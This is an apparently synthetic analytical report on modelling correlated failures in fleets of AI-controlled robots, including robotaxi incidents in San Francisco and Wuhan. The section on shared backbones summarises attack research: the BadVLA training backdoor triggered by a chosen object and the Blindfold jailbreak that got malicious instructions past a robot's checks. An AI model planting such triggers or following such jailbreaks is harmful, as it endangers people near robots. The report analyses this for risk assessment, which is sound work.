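# Estimating the risk that many AI-controlled robots fail together

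## Why an average failure rate does not describe a fleet

A robot fleet is a group of robots that share an operator or a safety-relevant component, such as a trained model or a server. Robotaxis, which carry passengers without a human driver, have the fullest public records of any deployed AI robots. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (Dimauro, 2026) reported that Waymo, an American robotaxi company, had 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and aimed for 20,000 by the end of 2027. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cited Bloomberg figures showing that more than 1,200 of Waymo's cars worked in San Francisco and more than 900 in Los Angeles. Factory, warehouse, delivery and humanoid robots also work in fleets, but their public records are far less complete.

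Robots in a fleet often run copies of the same robot policy, the trained model that turns sensor readings and instructions into actions. They may also take the same software updates and depend on the same servers, mobile networks and remote staff. This makes a fleet easier to improve, since every robot can receive a better policy, but a fault in something they share can stop or misdirect many robots at once.

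An operator, insurer or city that wants to prepare for many robots failing together needs a fleet risk model. Such a model estimates the probability of each number of robots failing together and of the resulting harm, and shows how uncertain those estimates are. Nobody has published one based on field data. People can usually calculate an average failure rate, but fleets with very different patterns of failure can have the same average.

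### Failure rate and exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. The natural unit of exposure depends on the failure and may be robot-hours, miles, software releases or days of service in a city.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a day in which 96 robots packed phones while cloud servers computed their actions from a shared policy. The researchers logged 30 faults on 22 of the robots in 660 robot-hours, or one fault per 22 robot-hours. Nineteen of the faults began with computing or the network, nine with hardware, and two with a robot that was not ready to start.

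Some of these faults happened together. When a host computer ran out of memory, robots 44 to 47 stopped within two minutes of each other. If faults were independent and occurred at the day's average rate, only one or two such runs out of a hundred would have four faults starting within two minutes. The researchers counted faults that began within two minutes of each other as one event, which reduced the 30 faults to 19 events. The rate of one fault per 22 robot-hours is correct, but it would be the same if the 30 faults had come one at a time or all in the same minute.

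The right measure of exposure also depends on the type of failure. The 96 robots accumulated 660 robot-hours in just under seven hours of working time. The rate of joint failures should be calculated from the 660 robot-hours, because every robot-hour gives some joint a chance to fail. But all 96 robots used the same cloud servers, so their exposure to a server outage was just under seven hours, and a fleet ten times larger would not have increased it.

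### One thousand robots

If each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, the operator should expect an average of one failure a day (1,000 × 0.001).

If failures are independent, learning that one robot has failed doesn't change the probability that any other robot fails. The number of failures in a day then follows the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in a run of coin tosses. No robot fails on about 37% of days, one fails on another 37%, and two fail on 18%. The probability of ten or more failures in a day is about one in ten million. Such a day would occur about once every 25,000 years on average, so the operator could reasonably staff its recovery team for three or four breakdowns a day.

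Now suppose 5% of each robot's failure probability comes from a common shock, a single random event that can make many robots fail together. In this example, the shock has a probability of 0.00005 a day and stops all 1,000 robots. The remaining failures stay independent. On average, the shock contributes 0.05 failures a day (1,000 × 0.00005) and the independent failures contribute 0.95, so the expected number is still one a day. But the whole fleet now stops about once every 20,000 days, or 55 years.

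That shock adds exactly as much to the average as one extra robot breaking down every 20 days. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) objected to defining risk as probability times consequence because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance. They preferred to describe risk by probability *and* consequence, keeping both values.

More operating time does not quickly reveal whether a shock can make many robots fail together. After a million robot-days, which this fleet completes in 1,000 days, the operator would have logged roughly 950 independent failures, enough to estimate their rate to within a few percent. But there is a 95% chance that the shock would not yet have occurred, and the log would then look the same as one from a fleet with only independent failures and a slightly lower failure rate.

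### How failure correlation widens the spread

Failure correlation, r, measures how much two robots' failures coincide, from 0 when they are independent to 1 when they always fail together. It equals the probability that both fail on the same day minus p², all divided by p(1 − p), where p is each robot's daily probability of failure and p² is the probability that both would fail if they were independent. In the example with the shock, two given robots both fail with a probability of about 0.000051 a day, compared with 0.000001 under independence, so r is about 0.05. If one robot has failed today, any other given robot has about a 5% chance of having failed too, compared with 0.1% under independence.

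When common and separate events both arrive at random, as in a model in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (2009), the correlation between two equally exposed units equals the share of each unit's events that comes from the common source. This is why r matches the shock's 5% share.

The effect on the fleet appears in the variance, the average squared distance between the number of failures in a day and its mean. For N robots it is

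N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) r].

Hisakado, Kitsukawa and Mori give this formula for any set of interchangeable units in *Correlated Binomial Models and Correlation Structures*. It adds two kinds of term. Each of the N robots contributes its own variance, p(1 − p), and each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of robots contributes r times that amount. A large fleet has far more pairs than robots, so even a small r can matter a lot.

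With r = 0, the variance in the example is 0.999, or about 1. With r = 0.05, it is 0.999 × (1 + 999 × 0.05), or about 51. Nearly all of the increase comes from the one day in 20,000 when all the robots stop. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, rises from about one robot to about seven.

Enlarging the fleet does not solve this problem. With 20,000 robots and the same p, the expected number of failures rises to 20 a day. If failures are independent, the standard deviation is 4.5, or 22% of the mean, compared with 100% at 1,000 robots. With r = 0.05, it is about 141, still seven times the mean. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) has a similar theorem for financial software agents that run on one foundation model. Under the theorem, the risk from separate faults averages out as the number of agents grows, but the risk from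 a shock to the shared model does not. The same arithmetic applies to robots, provided that the shock reaches every machine.

Knowing the correlation still does not determine how many robots will fail together. In *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019) studied loan defaults, which follow the same mathematics as robot failures. They proved that the number of failures can have any distribution consistent with a given average. For example, a fleet of 1,000 robots that averages one failure a day could lose exactly one robot every day, or it could lose all 1,000 at once every 1,000 days on average and none on the other days.

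Two fleets with the same average and the same correlation can still face very different risks. If, instead of a shock to the whole fleet, a shock stopped 100 randomly chosen robots about once in 200 days, and independent failures fell to 0.5 a day, the average would again be one failure a day and r would again be about 0.05. But this operator would have 100 robots stop at once nearly twice a year and would almost never lose the whole fleet, so it would need quite different preparations.

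### Shared defects, simultaneous failures and spreading failures

People often use "correlated failure" for three situations: every robot has the same defect, many robots fail at the same time, or one robot's failure causes another's. Each can occur without the others, and a fleet risk model has to treat them differently.

A latent defect is a fault that is present in every copy of the software but shows only under certain conditions. For example, a policy might make a car stop dead at a rare arrangement of roadworks. All 1,000 cars have this defect, but if each car encounters such roadworks independently, with a probability of 0.001 a day, the stops are also independent and the number per day has a variance of about 1.

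Whether failures happen together depends on the trigger condition, the circumstances under which the defect produces a failure. Suppose the trigger is heavy rain, which falls on 5% of days and raises each car's failure probability to 0.01 on those days. The probability on dry days is about 0.0005, so the average over the year is still 0.001. Ten or more cars fail on just over half of the rainy days, or about ten days a year. If failures were independent, a day like that would be expected about once every 25,000 years. The cars do not affect one another, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.004, which an analyst might well round to zero.

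Many robots can also fail together without sharing a defect in their policy. A power cut, a dead mobile network or an overloaded host computer will stop them however good their software is. According to another theorem in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, even a fleet in which every agent runs a different model can carry a risk that diversification does not remove, if the agents' responsiveness varies with their environment. Buying robots from several makers therefore helps against a defect in one maker's policy but may do little against an event that affects the whole fleet, such as a storm.

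Reliability engineers use the term "common-cause failure", which has no standard definition, according to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note from the nuclear industry. A workable definition is the failure of two or more robots within a short time from one shared cause, meaning anything whose fault or change can affect many robots at once. The length of that time must be specified as a number. The two-minute window in *Learning from Fleet Experience* suits robots at fixed stations, but a defect that appears only in rain might need a window of a day.

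In a spreading failure, one robot's failure causes others. A stalled car can block a lane and trap the cars behind it, or a warehouse robot can drop its load in an aisle that others need. How far failures spread depends on the branching ratio, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. At a ratio of 0.5, one initial failure leads to an average of two failures in total, counting the first, and at 0.9 the average is ten. In the model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk*, cascades stay bounded when the ratio is below 1 and can spread to a large part of the fleet when it is above 1. Dividing the fleet into separate segments lowers the ratio. Failures need a physical or operational route to spread between robots, so the ratio will depend on street layout, traffic and spare staff as much as on software.

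Investigators cannot tell from stop times alone why a group of robots failed together. If twenty self-driving cars stop in one district within ten minutes, the cause could be rain, a network outage or a stalled car blocking the rest. Retraining the driving policy would help with rain but would not fix a network outage.

### What a finished model would give

Kaplan and Garrick held that risk is a whole curve, and that the curve's mean is not enough to convey it. To draw the curve, the analyst lists the scenarios, gives each a probability and an amount of damage, sorts them by damage, and adds up the probabilities starting from the worst. The running total at each amount of damage is the probability of at least that much damage. When the damage is a number of deaths, engineers call this an FN curve, and TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* traces its use to the nuclear industry of the 1960s.

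The table gives points on such a curve for the fleet of 1,000 robots in which the rare shock hits every machine. For comparison, it also includes the fleet with independent failures and the fleet in which a shock stops 100 robots about every 200 days. Each entry is the probability that at least one day in a year has at least the given number of failures. All three fleets average one failure a day.

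| Robots failing on one day | Independent failures | Rare shock to all 1,000 | Frequent shock to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 74% | 66% | 85% |
| 10 or more | 0.004% | 1.8% | 84% |
| 100 or more | practically 0 | 1.8% | 84% |
| All 1,000 | practically 0 | 1.8% | practically 0 |

A real fleet has many shared causes of failure, some affecting more robots than others, so its curve would fall more gradually. The curve would also be uncertain. If the evidence could only place the shock's share of failures between 1% and 20%, the yearly probability of losing the whole fleet would be between about 0.4% and 7%. To represent this kind of uncertainty, Kaplan and Garrick asked for a family of curves. They also asked for an extra scenario, called "other", to assign some probability to whatever the analyst failed to think of.

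The number of stopped robots does not measure the total harm, so a fleet risk model must also estimate a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible amount of total harm in a period, including the rare large ones. Fontana and colleagues could calculate the loss on a set of loans by adding up the loans that default. Simple addition underestimates the loss when robots fail together, because they have to wait for the same technicians. If a technician needs ten minutes per robot, 1,000 separate breakdowns cause about 170 robot-hours of downtime, but 1,000 simultaneous breakdowns with ten technicians on duty cause about 8,400.

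To build the model, the analyst first decides which stops count as one event and lists the shared causes that could produce it. The analyst then collects failure records together with their exposure, and estimates how strongly failures are linked, using both those records and tests of whether copies of a policy fail on the same inputs. Simulation uses these estimates to predict the size and duration of fleet failures. Finally, the analyst tests the predictions against events that were not used to fit the model. An early mistake affects every later step. For example, recording robots 44 to 47 as four unrelated faults makes the fleet's failures look more independent than they were.

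## What existing models calculate and why none covers a whole fleet

No published model uses field data to estimate the risk for a whole fleet of deployed robots. However, operators have detailed logs of their own robots and may have private models, and several published models cover part of the problem.

A search can't prove that no model of fleet-level risk exists, but people with good reason to use one report that they have none. Failure-First, a group that studies attacks on robots and sells related services, states in its brief *Cross-Embodiment Vulnerability Assessment for Shared VLM Backbones* that quantified models of fleet-level risk "do not yet exist". The brief is undated, but its latest references are from March 2026. Five months later, two researchers at the US Federal Reserve published the most developed theory of joint failures among AI agents and described fitting it to real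 data as an unsolved problem.

### The argument from shared components

Most people who worry about fleet failures start from how the robots work. Many new robot policies have two parts. A vision-language model, or backbone, interprets camera images and instructions, and an action head turns the result into motor commands for one type of robot. Different robots can use the same backbone. Failure-First, for example, lists Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5 as the model behind humanoids from Boston Dynamics, Apptronik and Agility. The group argues that all three robots share any weakness in the backbone, despite having different bodies and owners. At least 30 of the 42 types of attack in its collection target the backbone rather than the action head.

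*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) makes the broader argument that AI agents built on the same or similar models may fail in the same way at the same time.

Identical copies of a policy clearly have identical defects. It is much less certain that robots that share only a backbone will fail on the same inputs, and the brief's evidence for this is weak. Failure-First cites one experiment on transfer between robots, and reports that one attack, BadVLA, worked almost every time on both Pi-0 and OpenVLA without modification. The citation has the wrong title and year. The main experiments in *BadVLA* (2025) used four variants of OpenVLA and another model, SpatialVLA, all in simulation. The attacker tampers with a model's training so that the robot misbehaves when it sees a chosen object, such as a red mug. Every copy of the tampered model would have this weakness, but a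 robot whose backbone came from an untampered source would not.

The brief also gives a 93.2% success rate for Blindfold, a method for getting robots to carry out malicious instructions, and describes it as applying to all robots in physical environments. The published paper, *Jailbreaking Embodied LLMs via Action-level Manipulation* (2026; the brief gives a different title), reports a physical experiment with 20 malicious instructions on a robot that used the language model GPT-4o. Eighteen got past the security checks, and the robot completed 12 of the tasks. Some of the brief's other figures come from very small samples. One attack succeeded in all ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate of about 70%.

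Even an accurate success rate would not give the risk to a fleet. Failure-First reports that one type of attack succeeds 30.4% of the time on the Gemini backbone and concludes that the attack affects all three humanoids simultaneously. Suppose an attacker tries it once on each of 100 robots. If the outcomes are independent, about 30 robots will fail, and rarely fewer than 20 or more than 40. If the attack always has the same outcome on every copy, there is a 30.4% chance that all 100 robots will fail and a 69.6% chance that none will.

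The argument from shared components therefore leaves four quantities open:

- **How often failures start.** Failure-First has 134,321 test results, but they contain no exposure in robot-hours. To get a yearly probability, an analyst would also need to know how often people attack robots in service, or how often an accidental trigger condition occurs.
- **How many robots fail.** Only robots that have the weakness and meet the trigger condition can fail together. Further training can change which robots have it. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), one planted weakness still worked 95.3% of the time after users retrained the model for their own tasks, but another worked only 31.7% of the time.
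- **How long they stay out of service.** An operator might fix the problem in minutes by restoring the previous software, or might have to send a technician to every robot.
- **How much harm results.** A warehouse robot that stops may only delay a parcel, while the same defect in a moving car could injure someone.

### A theory of agents that share one model

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) replaces the verbal argument with a mathematical one. It covers software agents that take actions with real consequences in areas such as finance, programming and medical triage. The paper is preliminary and does not represent the Federal Reserve's views.

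In their basic model, the harm from agent k in one episode of operation is

L_k = a_k J + ξ_k.

J is a common shock that equals M with probability p and zero otherwise. The number a_k measures how exposed agent k is to the shock, and ξ_k is the harm from the agent's own faults, which averages μ. Average exposure across the fleet is set to 1, so the expected harm per agent is Mp + μ.

To measure the danger of bad episodes, Nagaraj and Lee use expected shortfall, the average harm in the worst few percent of episodes. If τ is 0.95, for example, expected shortfall is the average over the worst 5%. They prove that as the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average harm per agent approaches

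Mp / (1 − τ) + μ,

provided that p is no greater than 1 − τ. This is the result mentioned in the previous section, that only the agents' own faults average out as a fleet grows.

In their example, M is 1, μ is 0.15, and the shock strikes in 3% of episodes. In a large fleet, the episodes with a shock are the worst ones, so they make up three-fifths of the worst 5%. Expected shortfall is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.15, or 0.75, while the expected harm is only 0.18. A simulation with fleets of up to 2,048 agents gave an expected shortfall of 0.752.

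The simulation confirms the algebra but doesn't show whether a shock in 3% of episodes is realistic. If the shock struck in 0.3% of episodes, expected shortfall would be 0.21 and expected harm 0.153, a much smaller gap than at 3%. The choice of τ matters just as much. The rare shock from the previous section stops every robot with a probability of 0.00005 a day. For a very large fleet with those failure rates, the worst 5% of days would average about two stopped robots per thousand, because almost all of those days would have no shock. The worst 0.01% of days would average about 500 per thousand.

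Some of the assumptions also fit robots less well than software agents. In the theorem, average exposure stays constant as the fleet grows. That is reasonable for a defect that appears in every copy of a policy at once, but when a robotaxi company expands into new cities, its fleet's average exposure to a power cut in any one city falls. An operator can also limit how many robots a bad release reaches by installing each new release on 5% of them first.

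Another theorem concerns irreversible harm. Nagaraj and Lee suppose that a shock makes each exposed agent take a catastrophic action with a probability of 50%, compared with 1% in normal conditions. If every agent is exposed and the shock again strikes in 3% of episodes, expected shortfall approaches 0.304 of the full harm per agent. If only half the agents are exposed, it falls to 0.157. Nagaraj and Lee assume that detection always comes too late, so controls that detect the action afterwards make no difference, and only prevention or lower exposure helps. A robot's emergency brake, however, may detect a bad command and still act before a collision, so whether detection can prevent harm depends on reaction times that engineers would have to measure.

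The theory also allows agents to influence one another. If each agent takes on 60% of the average harm of its peers, expected shortfall rises by a factor of 2.5. Analysts cannot tell from total failure counts whether a cluster was caused by this kind of influence, a hidden common factor or direct spread. To distinguish these causes, Nagaraj and Lee suggest, analysts would need to change how agents interact and observe the effect.

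Nagaraj and Lee state that all their parameters are illustrative, and that the incident record is too thin and changes too quickly to estimate the main ones. They also doubt that people should try to predict rare fleet failures at all. Bank supervisors faced a similar problem and responded in part with stress tests, in which they assume that a bad event has happened and estimate how much damage it would do. Nagaraj and Lee recommend the same approach for fleets.

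Stress tests would help an operator find out whether it has enough technicians for a fleet-wide stop. But an insurer can't set a premium from a stress test alone, and a city can't use one to decide whether to prepare for an event every two years or every two centuries. The formula for expected shortfall contains the shock's probability, p, so anyone who wants a number from it still has to estimate p.

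They do outline a way to use data, in which an analyst would regress a measure of fleet-wide harm on things an operator can observe, such as how many agents share a model and how long ago the model was last validated. In simulated data, such a regression explained 95% of the variation in risk when it included every relevant factor, and 53% when one shared factor was hidden. With a real fleet, nobody would know whether the regression was missing such a factor.

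### Common causes inside one vehicle

Engineers have modelled common-cause failures within individual self-driving vehicles in much more detail. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways to arrange a car's computers so that it can drive on a motorway without human supervision. In one design, three channels each perform the whole driving task and two voters choose the majority result. The other three designs assign driving, checking and taking over to different components.

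The researchers described each design as a stochastic activity network, a diagram of possible states with random times for the moves between them. Software calculated the probability that the car was still working, had stopped safely or had reached an unsafe state after up to 35,000 hours of operation. Complex components, such as those that plan the car's path, failed once per 100,000 hours on average, and simple ones, such as voters, once per million hours. In the baseline, 12.5% of complex-component failures came from common causes that could disable two or more components at once. A failed complex component gave wrong outputs in 30% of cases and no output in the rest. When the system could not choose a safe action, a last-resort stop succeeded 85% of the time.

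No design was best on every measure. A layered design, with a separate checker for both the main driving system and its backup, was safest over the periods studied. The three-channel design kept the car working longest if its channels did not often disagree. But a car that keeps driving with failed parts has more time to reach an unsafe state, and over an unlimited period a different design had the highest probability of ending in a safe stop.

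Drago and colleagues also varied the common-cause share. Their parameter table gives a range of 5% to 20%, although their description of the results implies an upper value of 15%. The ranking of the designs by mean time to failure stayed the same, but the times themselves became longer as the share rose, because linked failures leave fewer separate occasions on which something goes wrong. In a simplified example, a car stops when any one of three complex components fails. With a 5% share, the components' independent failures occur at a combined rate of 2.85 per 100,000 hours and common-cause failures at 0.05, so the first failure comes after about 34,500 hours on average. With a 20% share, the rates are 2.4 and 0.2, and the average rises to about 38,500 hours.

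The same effect would appear in a fleet. If an operator judged its robots by the average time between days with a failure, stronger failure correlation would look like an improvement.

The study's failure rate for one car is not enough to calculate the risk to a fleet, because the study has no parameter for how failures in different cars are linked. In the baseline, a car has 1.25 common-cause failures per million hours. If 1,000 cars each drove 20 hours a day and these failures were independent between cars, some car in the fleet would have one about every 40 days. If the cause were instead a software fault that struck every car together, all 1,000 would fail at the same time about once every 110 years.

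The failure rates are preliminary estimates and values agreed with an industry working group. The researchers did not check the results against real vehicles, and they left out repairs. They present the study as a comparison of designs, which is a fair use of it. Its estimates of common causes inside a car should not be used for a fleet.

### Average crash rates

Robotaxi crash studies use field data. *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) compares Waymo's driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers in the same city. The human drivers had one crash per 15,414 miles. The paper assumes that one driver is mainly responsible for each two-vehicle crash, so it doubles this distance to estimate that a human driver is mainly responsible for one crash per 30,829 miles.

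They then asked how far driverless cars would have to travel without causing a crash to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as reliable as human drivers. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate, the cars would need to travel about three times the human distance, or 92,355 miles. For crashes with a meaningful risk of injury, the distance is about 510,000 miles.

By February 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had covered 1,240,569 miles and had 21 recorded crashes. Jäger and colleagues read the crash reports and judged the Waymo car to be at fault in five, or one per 248,000 miles. Assuming a constant crash rate, the standard formula gives, with 95% confidence, an average of at least 118,000 miles between such crashes, nearly four times the human figure. The comparison depends on their judgement of fault and on incomplete reports, but unlike the theoretical models, it uses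 real crashes and real miles.

If one faulty release had caused all five crashes on a single afternoon, the average would be the same, but the confidence limit would be wrong because the formula would count one event as five independent ones. Jäger and colleagues could not test for this because they had no information about software versions. For part of their analysis, they had to assume that all the cars in a group ran the same version.

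The crash total also leaves out stopped cars. The driverless fleet had 14 recorded disengagements, when the automated system stopped controlling the car, and the study rightly did not count these as crashes. But a server failure that stopped 1,000 robotaxis in traffic could cause a great deal of harm without adding to the crash total.

### How the models compare

Several other models include linked failures, but of different kinds. *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) models cyberattacks and hardware faults together in connected vehicles, using a copula, a function that combines separate probability distributions into a joint one. It finds that the timing of security patches strongly affects how closely the two kinds of failure are linked. Operators often send patches to a whole fleet, so the timing would matter for fleets too, but the model does not calculate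 how many vehicles fail.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that each run of a self-driving car's software is independent of the last. An assessor starts with beliefs about the failure rate and the correlation between successive runs, then updates them as the cars drive more miles. Using this method would make the confidence limits in crash studies more cautious, but it does not model the correlation between two cars at the same moment.

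*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) models a car at an intersection that may fail to detect a hazard, or may detect it and still respond badly. The failure rate of the driving policy had by far the largest effect on safety, though this result follows partly from values the researchers assigned. If it holds, it would be worrying for a fleet, since every car may run the same policy.

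*Learning from Fleet Experience* provides the closest thing to field data on joint failures, from a day of phone packing. Faults took up 1.3% of total robot time, or between eight and nine robot-hours. That total could result from all 96 robots stopping for about five minutes, or from two robots stopping for more than four hours each. The researchers wanted to show that learning could continue despite faults, so they did not need to estimate how often a larger failure might occur.

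| Work | Unit | Which failures it links | Severity | Source of the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagaraj and Lee | Fleet of software agents | Failures of agents exposed to one shock or to each other | Harm in abstract units | Illustrative values |
| Drago and colleagues | One self-driving car | Failures of components in the same car | Safe stop or unsafe state | Preliminary estimates and industry guidelines |
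| Jäger and colleagues | Miles driven | None | Minor crash or possible injury | Public crash and mileage reports |
| *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* | One connected vehicle | Cyberattacks and hardware faults | Failure only | Assumed attack times and failure distributions |
| *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* | Runs of driving software | One run and the next | Failure only | Prior beliefs, updated with test results |
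| *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* | One car at an intersection | Missed hazards and bad responses | Accident | Assigned values |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 96 robots for one day | Faults that begin close together | Robot downtime | Log of real robots |

An analyst could not build a fleet risk model by combining the best parts of existing models. For example, the common-cause share from Drago and colleagues and p in Nagaraj and Lee's theory are both probabilities of a common cause, but it would be a mistake to use one to estimate the other, because the first concerns computers inside a car and the second concerns a shock to many agents.

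### Why the gap persists

The people who could build a fleet risk model often lack either the records or a reason to publish. An operator has its own failure logs but may not know which other companies use the same backbone. The backbone's supplier may know its customers without seeing every failure of their robots. According to Failure-First, no registry shows which robots use which backbone, and companies that share a backbone have no common way to respond to a weakness in it.

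Incentives make this worse. Nagaraj and Lee show in their theory that when failures can spread between organisations, each one spends too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to others. The same probably applies to risk models, because a robotaxi company would pay for the data and analysis but share the benefit with other road users, the city and rival companies. Publishing the result could also expose the company to criticism or demands from regulators.

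Robot safety research has mostly focused on individual machines. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes controls such as force limits, virtual fences, collision sensors and better training data. These reduce the chance that a robot hurts someone, and some would work across a whole fleet if every robot had them. But an engineer can design and test them without asking how many robots might fail at once.

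Safety standards also focus on individual machines. Failure-First reads ISO 10218 (industrial robots) and ISO 13482 (personal care robots) as standards for individual robots that do not address weaknesses in a shared AI component. The group promotes its own standard, so it is not a neutral judge. For road vehicles, ISO 26262 includes reliability targets for electronic systems, and Drago and colleagues cite several earlier studies that calculated whether particular designs would meet them. These targets give engineers a reason to model one vehicle in detail.

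Two newer vehicle standards leave more of the decision to the developer. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument that a self-driving product is acceptably safe. A developer could include the probability of a fleet-wide failure under either standard, but neither sets a numerical limit for it.

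Public reporting rules have encouraged the use of average failure rates. Jäger and colleagues used data collected under California rules that required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report collisions within ten days and disengagements once a year. Outsiders can use those records to calculate failures per mile, but without software versions, the records are much less useful for working out whether several failures had the same cause.

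The EU's AI Act requires risk management and incident reporting for high-risk AI systems. Failure-First argues that a company's risk assessment may be inadequate if it ignores known weaknesses in a shared backbone, but acknowledges that the Act does not address coordinated disclosure by companies that share one. The brief expected the first of these duties to apply in August 2026, but the EU has since postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

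Insurers have a more direct financial interest in joint failures, since one shared fault could produce thousands of claims. So far, some have responded by limiting what they cover. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard policy wordings for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. It is unclear whether those exclusions would apply to a model that controls a robot, since it produces movements instead of text or images. An insurer that excludes robot fleets can avoid estimating how many claims could arrive together.

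## Defining a fleet failure and listing its shared causes

A fleet risk model first needs a definition of fleet failure that specifies the harm, the minimum number of robots involved, the time window and the area. A city might count every time at least ten robots block its roads within an hour, while an insurer might count only incidents in which robots injure people.

Whether an episode counts as a fleet failure can depend on the choice of harm. On 23 November 2026, Waymo paused its service in the San Francisco Bay Area before forecast storms and said it was keeping roads clear for emergency crews, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The pause was a fleet failure if the harm is lost service, but it may have prevented one if the harm is a blocked road.

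The time window determines whether episodes close together in time are one event or several. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) covers one pause and describes an earlier one on 18 November, after cars stopped on flooded streets in the city. The two pauses are separate events if the window is one day, but a single event if it is a week.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

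On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Sometimes a car also contacts remote assistance, off-site staff who answer robots' requests for help, to confirm that it can go, and waits for a reply.

Waymo (2026) gave the fullest account of that day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission on 30 January 2026. 829 of its vehicles operated in the blackout area at some point between noon and 11 pm. The first traffic signals went dark at about noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling some of them back because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 pm, requests to remote assistance surged, replies slowed, and some cars waited at dark intersections.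 Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day, except in places that still had no power.

During those 11 hours, the vehicles logged 1,593 stoppage events in the blackout area. California's rules define a stoppage event as a stop of 120 seconds or more in which an autonomous vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of the stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. After the rest, someone had to retrieve it, although some of those vehicles were parked out of the way of traffic.

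The number of stops can exceed the number of cars that stopped, and people often confuse the two. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis had stalled, but only 829 had operated in the area. They averaged 1.9 stops each, so some cars must have stopped more than once, and others may not have stopped at all. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) correctly reported nearly 1,600 stoppages and said that people had to move more than 60 vehicles by hand. The number of different cars that stopped is therefore between about 60 and 829. Modeling the 1,593 stops as separate robots would make the event almost twice as large as it could have been.

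The number of cars stopped *at the same time* is a different measure, and it matters more to anyone driving through the city. On average, it equals the number of stops that begin each minute multiplied by the average length of a stop in minutes. The 1,593 stops began at an average rate of 2.4 a minute. If stops lasted five minutes on average, about 12 cars were stationary at a time, but if they lasted half an hour, about 72 were. The number after 5 pm was probably well above the average. Waymo declined to tell the city's supervisors how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA, so outsiders cannot calculate the number accurately.

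Waymo objects to using the total as a measure of its effect on traffic, because not all the stops happened at dark signals. Some cars stopped because of congestion or other people's erratic driving, and some for routine reasons, such as waiting behind a stationary vehicle. It also says that, without an expert review of each stop, it can't always tell whether the car needed help.

This is a fair objection to reading all 1,593 stops as failures at dark signals. To estimate how many stops the blackout caused, an analyst would subtract the number the same fleet logs in the same area on an ordinary Saturday. If that number were 300, for example, the blackout would account for about 1,300. But Waymo claims confidentiality for its routine stoppage figures and released the blackout figures as an exception. The objection also goes too far, because the power cut caused some of the congestion, and stops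 in that congestion should count as caused by the blackout even if the cars were nowhere near a dark signal.

The city's account focuses on more serious harm. SFCTA lists at least 63 manual retrievals, which matches the 4% of stops after which the car did not drive on. The authority also counts at least three Waymos that got in the way of emergency crews. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and stopped cars held up fire crews heading to two fires, one of them at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and that emergency staff once waited 53 minutes on hold. The count for that one evening is therefore 1,593, 63 or three, depending on whether the harm is a two-minute stop, a vehicle that someone has to retrieve or an obstructed emergency crew.

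The choice of area matters just as much. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that six Waymos blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. If a fleet failure means at least five robots on a single road or at a single intersection, these are two failures. If the minimum is seven, only Alamo Square counts, and if it is ten, neither does. If the area is the whole blackout zone, all of them belong to one large event.

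### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Three months later, Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, had a mass stoppage in Wuhan. Police began receiving reports of stopped cars at around 8:57 pm (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). At least 100 vehicles were affected, according to a traffic officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The police reported no injuries and gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding.

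Many of the cars stopped in moving traffic. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos in which other vehicles had rear-ended some of them. One passenger's car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the traffic.

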